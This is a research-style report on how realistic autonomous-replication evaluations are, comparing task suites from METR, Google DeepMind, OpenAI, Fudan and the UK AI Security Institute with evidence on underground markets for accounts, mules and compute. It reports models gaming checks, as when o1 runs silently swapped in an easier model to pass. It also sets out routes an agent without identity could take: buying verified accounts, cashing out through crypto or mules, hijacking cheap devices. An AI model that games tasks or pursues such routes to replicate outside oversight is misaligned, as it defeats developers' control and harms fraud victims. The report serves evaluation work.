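# How realistic are the resource-acquisition routes assumed in autonomous replication evaluations?

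## Replication, resources and underground markets: the basic ideas

Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining resources and running copies of itself without human control. Researchers have tested AI systems for this ability since at least 2023, partly because a system that had it would be hard to contain. Its copies could keep running and multiplying on machines that its developer does not control. A test usually consists of several evaluation tasks, each with a stated goal, starting conditions and a rule for scoring success. In a typical task, the system tries to rent a server or open an account with a financial service. Both are examples of resource acquisition, which means getting the money, accounts and computing power that replication needs.

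People who commit crimes online need much the same things as an AI agent trying to replicate, and other people make a living by supplying them. They trade in underground markets, which are forums, shops or messaging channels where sellers offer illicit goods and services. Researchers have spent years measuring this trade, and evaluators can compare their tasks with those measurements.

That comparison has become more important as scores have risen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 self-replication tasks, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them. The Institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of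 real actions and cautions that passing them does not guarantee success in a real setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

### What counts as autonomous replication

The definition that matters most here comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the evaluation group METR. They call a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

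1. earn an income, whether legally (by freelancing, say) or through online crime;
2. turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power;
3. install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and a suitable computer can run the model. On its own, a model only produces output such as text. To act, it needs scaffolding, a program that gives the model its goal, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. The model and its scaffolding together are called an agent. Copying an agent therefore means transferring very large files to another machine and starting the agent there.

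The definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights from the company that trained it. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left theft out so that the threshold would still be useful if someone else had already leaked or stolen the weights. With an open-weight model, theft is unnecessary because the developer publishes the weights for download. When the agent does not have to steal the weights, much of the difficulty shifts to getting resources. The files cost almost nothing to copy, but a machine to run them on costs money for as long as it runs, and somebody has to agree to rent it out.

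Some definitions of self-replication leave out money. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating if it deploys a working replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) onto other machines without human supervision. An agent could do this on a cluster that someone else pays for, so a pass would be no evidence that it could cover its own costs.

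*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent and an agent replicating on its own initiative, and notes that the second case has additional barriers. A human accomplice can provide a name, a bank card and a first server, so resource acquisition matters most when the agent has no accomplice.

### A program that pays its own rent

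Software can use money to get machines, and machines to get money, without a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a fleet of servers that share freely licensed media. Each server has a Bitcoin wallet and follows fixed rules to manage its finances, which it checks every twelve hours. If it has less than 30 days of rent prepaid, it buys more. If it could pay for a new server and still keep enough to cover its running costs for a set period (about 90 days by default), it rents one, installs its own code there and sends it 40% of the Bitcoin left after the costs. If it has less than two days remaining, it sends its money to the richest live server in the fleet and lets its own lease run out.

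In simulation, a fleet given a lump sum of 10,000 euros grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With a simulated income, the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 servers started and 190 stopped.

The result isolates the economics of replication fairly well. If software has a steady income and a provider that will rent it machines, replication is largely a matter of managing money. But Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated the income, and they ran the code against replicas of the payment network and the hosting marketplace. A human also has to create the first wallet, buy the first server credit and start the first server. The experiment provides little evidence about how an AI agent would find a paying customer, or whether a real provider would keep renting to it.

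### Five links, followed by one agent

Those missing pieces fit into a chain of five links: identity, income, payment, computing power and survival. The 2023 definition names income and computing power but not identity or payment, though most ways of making money require both. Survival places the heaviest demands on the ability to change strategy.

The chain is easier to follow with an imaginary agent, made up of an open-weight model and its scaffolding. It runs on a single server that someone has paid for over the next few days. It has 100 dollars in a cryptocurrency wallet, but no accomplice and no legal identity, meaning it has no registered name, documents, address or face to show a camera. At each link in the chain, it has to deal with someone who can refuse.

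**Identity.** A cryptocurrency wallet is the one account the agent can open alone, since it needs only software and a secret key. Nearly everything else requires an account with a provider, such as an email service, a phone company, a freelancing site, or an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Some providers ask for little more than a working phone number. Others verify the customer's identity, a step banks call "know your customer" (KYC). The agent cannot truthfully pass this check, but it can look for a provider that does not check, persuade a person to open the account, or buy an account that someone else has opened.

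Buyers on underground markets deal with anonymous sellers, who may take the money and send nothing. Some markets offer escrow, in which a third party, often the market's operator, holds the payment until the buyer confirms that the goods work. Escrow protects the buyer only if the third party is honest. The scam rate is the share of purchases in which the buyer pays and gets nothing that works. The effective price is the expected cost of one working item, including failed purchases and handling. A large criminal group can treat failed purchases as overhead, but several in a row could use up the money of an agent that has only 100 dollars.

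Underground markets sell more than accounts. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) describes how specialists on underground forums sell different parts of an attack, so that a spammer, for example, can outsource most of the work. An agent therefore does not have to be good at every step if it can pay others for the ones it does badly.

To earn income, an agent with an account on a freelancing site still needs a client who accepts the work and a site that releases the payment, and either can refuse. If it turns to fraud, it needs victims and faces people whose job is to stop the money leaving. Threat models sometimes give this step little attention. In a hypothetical scenario in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an escaped agent pays for extra computing power from cryptocurrency accounts that it fills with "automated bug bounty submissions", meaning rewards that companies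 pay for reports of security flaws. This route is conceivable, particularly for a model that is good at finding flaws, but a company must still judge the report new and valid and agree to pay whoever sent it.

**Payment.** Earning money doesn't guarantee being able to spend it, most obviously for a thief. Cashing out means turning stolen or fraudulently obtained value into spendable money. Criminals avoid doing this through their own accounts because investigators would quickly identify them and large unexplained deposits make banks suspicious, as the European Banking Federation (2018) explained in a warning to the public. Instead, they use money mules, people whose accounts or identities receive illicit money and pass it on. The *money mule* page of AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, lists cash, bank transfers, virtual assets and prepaid cards among the ways mules move funds.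 Some mules do not know that they are helping criminals. The US Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* describes fraudsters who tell people a story and ask them to forward money from strangers or hand over access to their accounts.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that this link is the scarce one. Accounts for starting a fraud get cheaper with volume because scripts can register and run thousands of them. Cashing out doesn't get cheaper in the same way, since each account needs its own identity review and someone has to recruit and look after each mule. He and Loh, who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, draw the cost claim from earlier measurements of cybercrime. Their two case studies tested a fraud detector built on the claim, which supports it less strongly than measuring the costs would.

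They also note that the scarcity may ease where cryptocurrency exchanges have lax controls, or where criminals can automate the resale of digital goods. This exception closely fits the imaginary agent, which mostly needs servers rather than the money a human thief usually needs for rent and groceries. If a hosting provider takes cryptocurrency directly, the agent may never need a bank.

**Computing power.** Renting a server means paying to use a machine in someone else's data centre and controlling it over the internet. A large model generally needs a server with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that can do many calculations in parallel. The provider, as the counterparty, may check the customer's card, ask for documents or decline the order. Renting also uses up money quickly. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, 100 dollars would buy 50 hours and leave nothing for accounts.

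The agent could instead take over machines that belong to other people. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine hardware types. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while larger open-weight models completed the whole sequence in a simplified setting. An agent that replicated this way would not need an identity, customers or a bank. It would have to contend with the devices' owners and whoever defends the networks, so tasks about buying servers would provide only weak evidence about this route.

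**Survival.** An agent can lose the resources it acquires. A hosting company may shut down its server after a complaint, for example, or an exchange may freeze its balance. A takedown is the removal of a site, server, account or market by a provider or the police. The lifetime of any of these is how long it works before someone suspends, seizes or abandons it. For the number of copies to rise, the agent's income must cover the cost of both replacing what it loses and expanding. This report calls this requirement the growth condition.

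Takedowns hit sellers too, but the trade appears to survive them. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the market for tools that hide malicious software from detection, cites eleven years of data from one large forum showing that supply and demand stayed structurally stable after major marketplaces were taken down. This stability helps buyers in general, but a buyer with only 100 dollars left could still lose it all if the money was in escrow during a takedown.

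### When an evaluation task is unrealistic

Any resource-acquisition task raises two questions. The first is whether an agent with no legal identity would face similar obstacles, at a similar cost, when dealing with real counterparties. The second is whether passing or failing the task should change our estimate of whether, or how fast, the agent could replicate.

A task can be too easy, so that passing it overstates what the agent could do outside the test. Testers may give the agent a verified account, as often happened in the 2023 task suite so that later steps could be tested separately, or a mock provider may accept any correctly formatted order.

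A task can also be harder than what a real agent would face, a problem that gets less attention. Testers may require the agent to pass an identity check alone, when a real agent could use a provider that runs no check or pay a person to pass it. Responsible testers also cannot let an agent defraud real people, so their tests leave out some options open to a criminal. An agent's failure under these rules can therefore reassure people more than it should.

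A task can reproduce its step faithfully and still be uninformative, because anyone can buy the result cheaply. Suppose an agent fails to register a batch of email accounts. If sellers deliver working ones for less than the price of an hour's computing, the agent's ability to register them itself makes little difference. The forecast depends on the bottleneck, the step whose improvement would most raise the chance or speed of replication.

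One task can have more than one of these faults. A mock identity check might be too easy because it is more lenient than a real bank's, and also irrelevant if the agent can afford to buy accounts that are already verified. Which fault matters more depends on what those accounts cost, how many of them work, and how long they last.

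## What each evaluation task tests and what it hands the agent

Two evaluation tasks can have the same name but test very different things. In a task called "rent a server and install a model", the agent might have to find a provider, open an account and pay, or it might only have to type commands into an account that a researcher has already opened and paid for. An evaluator can tell these apart by listing every resource the task involves, including accounts, money, documents, machines and software, and asking where the agent gets each one.

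Supplied resources are those the testers set up before the run starts, such as a cloud account or a debit card. Simulated resources are those the agent must get from a person or service that is part of the test, such as a mock bank. Obtained resources come from someone outside the test.

For anything in the last group, the evaluator should also ask whether someone could have refused the agent. Anybody can download free software or create a cryptocurrency wallet, so a task that requires only these leaves out the refusals that make resource acquisition hard. Writing down what the rules forbid also helps.

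Most of this audit is routine when testers publish full instructions. Kinniment and colleagues define a task by four sets of instructions. One gives the agent its goal. The setup instructions list what a human must prepare, which identifies the supplied resources. The simulation instructions specify when a human should step in and whom to impersonate, which identifies the simulated resources. The evaluation instructions define what counts as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agent has to obtain anything else it needs.

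### The twelve tasks of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, and ran each once on each of 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Five tasks require the agent to find information: a password in a file system, the day's most-read BBC headlines, a figure from Wikipedia, the names of a company's new employees and the number of dogs in a picture. Two concern the agent's own software: writing a new language-model agent and making its scaffolding restart automatically after a crash.

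The other five tasks involve accounts, money or machines. The agent has to:

- create a working Bitcoin wallet;
- make a phone call through Twilio, a service that lets software place calls;
- install GPT-J, a free language model, on a rented server;
- retrain another model, LLaMA-7B, to handle longer texts;
- get a real student's university password with a phishing email, meaning one that impersonates a trusted sender.

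In four of these five tasks, the researchers supplied the account the task depended on. They gave the agent a Twilio account for the phone call, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account for the two tasks involving models, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing. The agent installing GPT-J therefore had to choose a suitable server, install the software and write some simple code, but it didn't have to persuade Amazon to accept it as a customer.

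The phishing task mixes all three kinds of resource. The student had agreed to take part, and human overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and decided how the student would respond. But the agent also needed web hosting for a fake login page, which the researchers neither supplied nor simulated. In the run they describe in detail, the agent tried to sign up with two real hosting companies. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. It had also made earlier mistakes, researching the wrong person and producing an unconvincing copy of the login page.

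Kinniment and colleagues say they supplied so much because their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers. If every task had begun with opening an account, most runs would have ended there, and all the scores would have jumped at the same time once models learned to do it. Supplying credentials was a sensible way to measure a range of skills, but as a result the suite provides little evidence about the identity link in the chain.

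Human supervision also limited the tests. Overseers had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with a person who had not consented, or do anything illegal or unethical. In one run, the agent encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, and the overseer ended the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task, so the run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the puzzle or found a person to do so.

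The overseers made things easier in one respect by replacing a model's ethical refusals to continue with sentences such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". They wanted to test the agents' ability, not their willingness. This is the right choice for an evaluator worried about stolen or open-weight models, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, two made the phone call, two found the Wikipedia figure and one listed the headlines. No agent completed the wallet, server or phishing tasks, although one created a wallet and then could not work out how to access its credentials. The scores are out of date because the models are from early 2023, but later test suites reuse much of the design.

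### Suites from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind calls the same ability "self-proliferation". *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), the report on a family of open-weight models from Google, compares three models on ten challenges that Phuong and colleagues had designed earlier that year, both from end to end and one step, or milestone, at a time. No model completed any challenge from end to end, even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 of the 45 milestones, Gemma 2 passed 22 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 16.

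In two of the ten challenges, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone when it tried them separately but failed the full challenge. Adding up scores on separate steps can therefore overstate what an agent can do when each step depends on the one before.

Riviere and colleagues also report how many bits of information an expert would have to give each model for it to solve all ten challenges (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 11,000 bits and Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 13,000. This measure can distinguish between models even when they all score zero. It works when the agent lacks knowledge, such as the right command to type, but would work less well when the agent lacks a bank account, because advice can't give it a legal identity.

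Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) summarise several of these challenges in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In one, the agent installs the free model Mistral 7B on a Google Cloud server and uses it to answer a simple question. In another, it downloads natbot, a free program that lets a language model browse the web, and adapts it to a model the testers have already installed. Both test technical skill, and the second requires nothing that an outsider could refuse to provide.

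OpenAI's tasks follow a similar pattern. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company gave the model access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and asked it to load an open-source model there and make it available to other programs. A second task was to write a program that checks who is making a request and passes it on to OpenAI's models, which the card describes as "simple software engineering in service of fraud". A criminal might use such a program to resell access, but the task only covers writing the software, so the agent does not have to find paying customers. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials, though it completed some individual steps, such as logging into machines.

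OpenAI ran similar tasks on its later o1 models. According to the passage that Pan and colleagues quote from its system card, staff read every run that had passed and found that the models had silently left out major parts of the work. In several runs, a model had installed an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI decided not to count these as passes. Evaluators who rely on automatic scoring should also read the passing runs, because an agent can satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task.

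### When the testers provide the machine

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, got a very different result. They gave 32 open-weight models the same scaffolding and ten attempts each to copy themselves onto another machine. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of attempts. Success correlated with a model's score on a public benchmark of general ability (0.69), so the much stronger models released since would probably do better.

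The copying itself was real. The agent had to move its weights and program files across, notice that the list of required software was incomplete, install what was missing, and start both the model and the scaffolding. A researcher then sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded. In further tests, one model coped with target machines that lacked basic tools or free disk space, sometimes by deleting existing files.

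The way the agent got a machine was much less realistic. Its instructions contained a user ID and a password-like secret. It sent these to a login service that the researchers had modelled on Google Cloud's, which gave it a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. The original and the copy ran in two containers on one physical server in the laboratory. Pan and colleagues call this step "resource acquisition", but the agent only had to use credentials it had been given. They say elsewhere that they provide the computing resources and treat acquiring them as a separate question. Their scoring rule requires only that the copy be running when the trial ends, so the experiment doesn't test how long a copy would last.

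Modest open-weight models succeeded where Google and OpenAI had reported failure. Pan and colleagues credit their scaffolding and argue that the companies had not drawn out what their models could do. That may well be part of the explanation, but the tasks also differed. The Fudan agents worked on a prepared local network with their own files at hand, while some of the company tasks required agents to set up servers on a commercial cloud. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed without running the same models on both sets of tasks.

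Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an outside review that graded 19 studies on whether they measure what they claim to, cover all of it, and carry over to the real world. They gave the Fudan study a good mark for measuring what it claims to and cautionary marks for coverage and real-world relevance, noting that it does not show the whole replication loop. They call it "weakly plausible" evidence that AI systems can replicate, a label that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of replication. None of the 19 studies got a top mark for carrying over to the real world, and the reviewers suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous abilities could earn one.

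The table applies the audit to seven of these tasks.

| Task | Supplied | Simulated | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a Bitcoin wallet (Kinniment and colleagues) | A virtual machine | Nothing | A wallet, which nobody can refuse |
| Make a phone call (Kinniment and colleagues) | A Twilio account | Nothing | The call |
| Install GPT-J (Kinniment and colleagues) | An AWS account and its access keys | Nothing | A server within that account; free model files |
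| Phish a student's password (Kinniment and colleagues) | An email account and a debit card | The student's replies | Web hosting from an outside company |
| Adapt a web-browsing agent (Google DeepMind, as Pan and colleagues describe it) | An installed model | None described | Free software |
| Load a model in the cloud (*GPT-4o System Card*) | Access to an Azure account | None described | A working model within that account |
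| Copy itself to another machine (Pan and colleagues) | Credentials, the target machine and the agent's own files | A cloud login service | Missing software packages |

Only the phishing task requires an outside company to accept the agent as a new customer. In the other rows, the agent already has the necessary account or needs only things that are free to everyone.

Some other tests only partly fit this pattern. *SOCK* (2025) grades replication and persistence at a computer's command line, which keeps results reproducible. In tests where the agent first breaks into the target machine, such as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent obtains access itself instead of being given it. These break-in tests are the main new results from 2026, but they are not relevant to tasks that involve buying.

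### The AI Security Institute's scores

The UK AI Security Institute's tasks come closer to including the missing refusals. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two examples, passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The rise from under 5% to over 60% concerns 11 of the suite's 20 tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the agent onto it and keeping it running there.

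The UK AI Security Institute calls these tasks "simplified versions of the analogous real-world actions", and anyone using the scores needs to know how they were simplified. A task about an identity check might supply the documents, replace the bank with a mock website, or do both. The *Trends Report* does not list the simplifications in each task, and the Institute withholds details of high-risk tasks for a good reason, to prevent misuse. As a result, readers cannot fill in a row of the table from the report.

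It also complicates the finding that models do best at the early steps, obtaining computing power and money. Those steps may be easier for an AI agent, or testers may have had to simplify them more, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Testers can have an agent copy files between two test machines, which is close to the real task, but they cannot responsibly have it deceive a real bank.

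As the UK AI Security Institute points out, an agent in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. If replication took five independent steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). With up to three tries per step, its chance at each would rise to about 94%, and its chance of completing all five to about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because an average score across tasks is not really a probability for each step, but they show how much success depends on whether the agent can retry a failed step. Retrying is free in a test, but in an underground market it costs money, and a provider that has spotted one false application may look harder at the next.

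### What a pass and a fail can show

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than real replication. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate under messy real-world conditions would solve most or all of them. If that is right, an agent that fails most of them probably cannot replicate. Passing every task would not show that an agent can replicate, since it might still fail at something harder.

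OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, likewise states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

A made-up example shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent could replicate in the real world. If it could, it would pass the task 95% of the time. If it could not, it would still pass 60% of the time, because the task is simplified. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

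odds after the result = odds before × P(result if it can replicate) ÷ P(result if it cannot)

A pass raises the estimate from 20% to 28%, and a failure lowers it to 3%. But models might get better at the simplified task without getting better at the real one, so that even an agent that could not replicate passes 90% of the time. A pass would then raise the estimate to only 21%, and a failure would lower it to only 11%. As scores climb, a test built to rule out replication can lose most of its value whether the agent passes or fails, so evaluators need harder tasks.

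Even a failure rules out replication only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent had enough attempts. If it fails all of *n* independent attempts, success rates up to 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) remain compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. An agent that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts in about one of every nine tests, yet it might do well if attempts cost little.

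Testers must also draw out the best the model can do. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model, since someone could build better scaffolding or train the model further. OpenAI likewise treats the abilities shown in a single elicitation attempt as a lower bound. The Fudan result lends some support to this concern, however much of that result is due to the scaffolding.

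Testers most easily overlook the condition that the task must be unavoidable. A task can be easier than replication as a whole without being a necessary part of it. An agent that earned its money from honest freelance work would not need to phish anybody, so failing the phishing task does not show that it cannot replicate. Nor does failing an identity check, if the agent can buy an account that somebody else has already verified. The claim about the 12 tasks allows for this by saying "most or all", but a score on one task does not. The failure must also be the agent's own, which it was not when the overseer ended the session at the CAPTCHA.

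A pass is most informative when the evaluator also reports what the testers supplied. A pass on the GPT-J task would support the claim that an agent given a funded AWS account can install and run a language model, but not the broader claim that the agent can replicate onto cloud servers. The evaluator would still need to find out whether an agent with no legal identity could get such an account, what it would cost, and how long the agent could keep it.

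### Replication in the developers' safety frameworks

The consequences of a model passing depend partly on the developer's safety framework, a document that says which abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Replication was once prominent in these frameworks. In OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, as Pan and colleagues quote it, a model would reach the highest risk level if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". The word "profitably" made resource acquisition part of the threshold.

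OpenAI changed this in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed autonomous replication and adaptation under "Research Categories", areas that could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for "Tracked Categories". OpenAI wrote that it was still developing threat models and evaluations for these areas. A high score on replication tasks therefore no longer reaches a separate threshold in that framework, although it could still affect other judgements.

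Google DeepMind's priorities had moved in a similar direction by the middle of that year. The *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) evaluates the company's models of that generation against "Critical Capability Levels" in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's. The four areas do not include self-proliferation, which Google had tested for Gemma 2 a year earlier.

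Anthropic's early evaluations also covered replication. Pan and colleagues describe them as measuring, among other things, whether a model could make meaningful progress towards accumulating resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is the ninth version, and the company lists eight earlier ones between September 2023 and May 2026. Any citation of a threshold from the policy should therefore name the version in force when Anthropic tested the model.

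Part of OpenAI's old threshold remains under another heading, loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this risk to include a model evading its developer's control or autonomously doing what would be theft or extortion if a human did it. The framework sets out three tiers for the risk. None mentions replication, but one example of the highest tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself, and says they may change substantially.

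The phrase "against active countermeasures" describes a much harder test than any in the table. For an agent trying to support itself financially, the countermeasures would include a hosting company's security checks, a freelancing site's fraud team and a bank that freezes suspicious payments. The 2023 agents rarely got far enough to face such measures, and when one did, a routine security check on a sign-up form stopped it.

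## Buying accounts and identities: advertised prices against working ones

An agent that cannot get past a sign-up form may be able to buy an account someone else has opened. Whether it can afford one depends on the effective price per working account, which can be several times the advertised price. Sellers publish their prices, but it is much harder to find out how many purchased accounts work, and researchers have done so for only a few kinds of account.

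### How researchers measure these markets

Most studies start by scraping, which means using a program to save every listing on a market. Scraping is cheap and can cover thousands of sellers, but it records offers rather than sales. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that new owners use for deception, found 25,404 listings for social media accounts on one marketplace, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. It found disclosed amounts for only 1,590 sales, worth $1.16 million in total. The average asking price was therefore about $14,400, while the average disclosed sale price was about $730. Many sales happen privately, so the true sales total is probably much higher, but some of the asking prices are hard to take seriously, such as the 16 above $1 million.

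Some sellers even set prices they don't want anyone to pay. In *Plug and Prey?*, Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) analysed data from eight anonymous markets from 2011 to 2017 and found that sellers who ran out of stock sometimes raised the price enormously instead of removing the listing. One item priced at over $5,000 had a review calling it a "good product for $10".

Van Wegberg and colleagues estimated sales by counting each buyer's review as one purchase at the price listed at the time. If the reviews are genuine, this gives a minimum, because some buyers leave no review and others leave a single review after a bulk order. Fake reviews would inflate the estimate. Other researchers have weaker evidence of sales. *Criminal clickbait*, a study of adverts for stolen account credentials, tracked how many views each advert gained, which measures interest rather than purchases.

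Test purchases come closest to what an agent would experience. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission and help. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, buys fake engagement every year to see how much of it social media platforms detect and remove.

Test purchases have biases too. Thomas and colleagues placed a trial order with each seller before deciding whether to keep buying, so many of their orders went to sellers who had already delivered. A first-time buyer would probably do worse. The researchers also never logged in to the accounts, and relied on Twitter to confirm that the credentials were genuine. An account that works while idle may not last once somebody uses it.

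If police seize a market's servers, or someone leaks its database, researchers can see what people bought. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg (2021), in *Risky Business?*, used ground-truth data from an anonymous market to study how its sellers protected themselves from investigators. Internal records avoid inflated asking prices, but they usually cover a single market and end when the police or the leaker obtained them. A record of a payment also doesn't show that the goods worked.

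Researchers can responsibly buy only some kinds of accounts, which also limits the evidence. Thomas and colleagues had permission only from Twitter, so they could not test the Facebook, Google and Yahoo accounts that many of the same sellers offered. Buying a verified bank account would be harder to justify, since it could mean paying a criminal for the use of a real person's identity. The measurements are therefore better for cheap accounts with weak checks than for the accounts that matter most to an agent trying to handle money.

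### The argument that open markets fill with cheats

In the 2000s, much of the trade in stolen data took place in public chat channels, where sellers asked between 50 cents and 12 dollars for a stolen card number, even when the card gave access to thousands of dollars. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, argued that sellers would offer something supposedly worth 2,000 dollars for 50 cents because much of what was on offer was worthless.

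Their argument builds on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", named after American slang for a bad used car. Suppose an item's quality, *q*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5*q*. If everyone could see the quality, every item would sell. If only sellers can see it and the going price is *p*, sellers whose items have quality above *p* stay away, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. The same is true at any price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every item more than its seller does.

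Herley and Florêncio argued that the chat channels met Akerlof's conditions better than used-car lots do. A buyer of stolen credentials could not inspect them before paying, know whether the seller had already sold them to others, or reverse the payment. Honest sellers couldn't prove their honesty, because anyone can edit a screenshot of an account balance. Buyers could report a cheat, but the cheat could return under a new name.

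Cheating therefore works like a tax on every purchase. People can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with a reliable partner, so Herley and Florêncio expected the valuable trade to move into gangs and alliances. They expected the open channels to be left with newcomers, cheats and people selling goods they could not turn into money themselves, and wrote that anyone hoping to trade profitably with strangers there was "almost certain to be cheated".

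This would be bad for the imaginary agent with 100 dollars, because it has no partners and no reputation among criminals. But Herley and Florêncio could not measure the scam rate, since none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale, so they worked out an example. Suppose a stolen card number could yield 350 dollars of fraud on average, and banks stop 90% of it, leaving 35 dollars. Buyers pay 3.50 dollars and insist on doubling their money, so they need to get back 7 dollars on average. If *x* is the share of sellers who cheat, then 35 × (1 − *x*) = 7, so *x* is 80%.

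The estimated scam rate depends heavily on how much fraud the banks stop. If they stop 98%, a working card number yields 7 dollars, buyers double their money if no seller cheats, and the same calculation gives a scam rate of zero. Low prices could mean that many sellers cheat, or that honest sellers are offering goods that are hard to use.

### What escrow and reputation changed

Later markets gave buyers some of the protection that the chat channels lacked. The eight markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied used escrow, reviews and rules that an administrator enforced. By a conservative estimate, sellers on these markets took at least 15 million dollars for cybercrime goods and services over the period studied. Strangers can evidently trade when a third party holds the money and buyers can read about a seller's past sales. Reviews are particularly useful to newcomers, who can learn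 from other buyers' mistakes.

The goods on sale fit the other half of Herley and Florêncio's argument rather well. Van Wegberg and colleagues sorted the goods that criminals buy for their businesses into ten categories, each with a median asking price between about 5 and 16 dollars. They expected rare and valuable flaws in popular software to sell elsewhere, through specialised markets or private deals. They explain this using transaction cost economics, the study of when businesses buy something rather than make it themselves. Strangers can easily trade standard goods, because a dissatisfied buyer can go to another seller, but buyers of custom or risky goods prefer to deal with people they know.

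An account with a working password is a fairly standard good, much more so than a bank account in a particular country with a clean history and a person available to answer questions. If the theory is right, an agent buying from strangers would have much more trouble finding the bank account.

Escrow holders can cheat too. Evolution, one of the eight markets, closed in an exit scam when its operators disappeared with their customers' funds. Not every seller uses escrow. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* compares one forum that encourages, and sometimes requires, the use of its own escrow service with another where buyers mostly rely on reputation, recommendations and free trials. Some sellers run their own shops and publish their own ratings. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of shops that sell accounts, includes one that advertises more than 2,500 sales and a rating of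 4.9, but a buyer has no obvious way to check either number.

The Twitter purchases are a direct measurement, and the results were much better than the 2009 argument would suggest. Sellers filled 140 of 144 orders, 90% of them within three days, even though many advertised on public websites. Cheating was still common. Eight sellers tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Sellers also resold 6% of the accounts to other customers, which was possible because the researchers had left the passwords unchanged. Four small sellers resold nearly everything they had supplied.

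One likely reason this market worked is that a thousand accounts cost only about 40 dollars and were cheap to produce, so a seller who took the money and delivered nothing would gain little and lose a regular customer. Some sellers offered 48 hours of support, which the researchers used to get duplicates replaced. Sellers would be more tempted to cheat when selling a single expensive account to a buyer who is unlikely to return.

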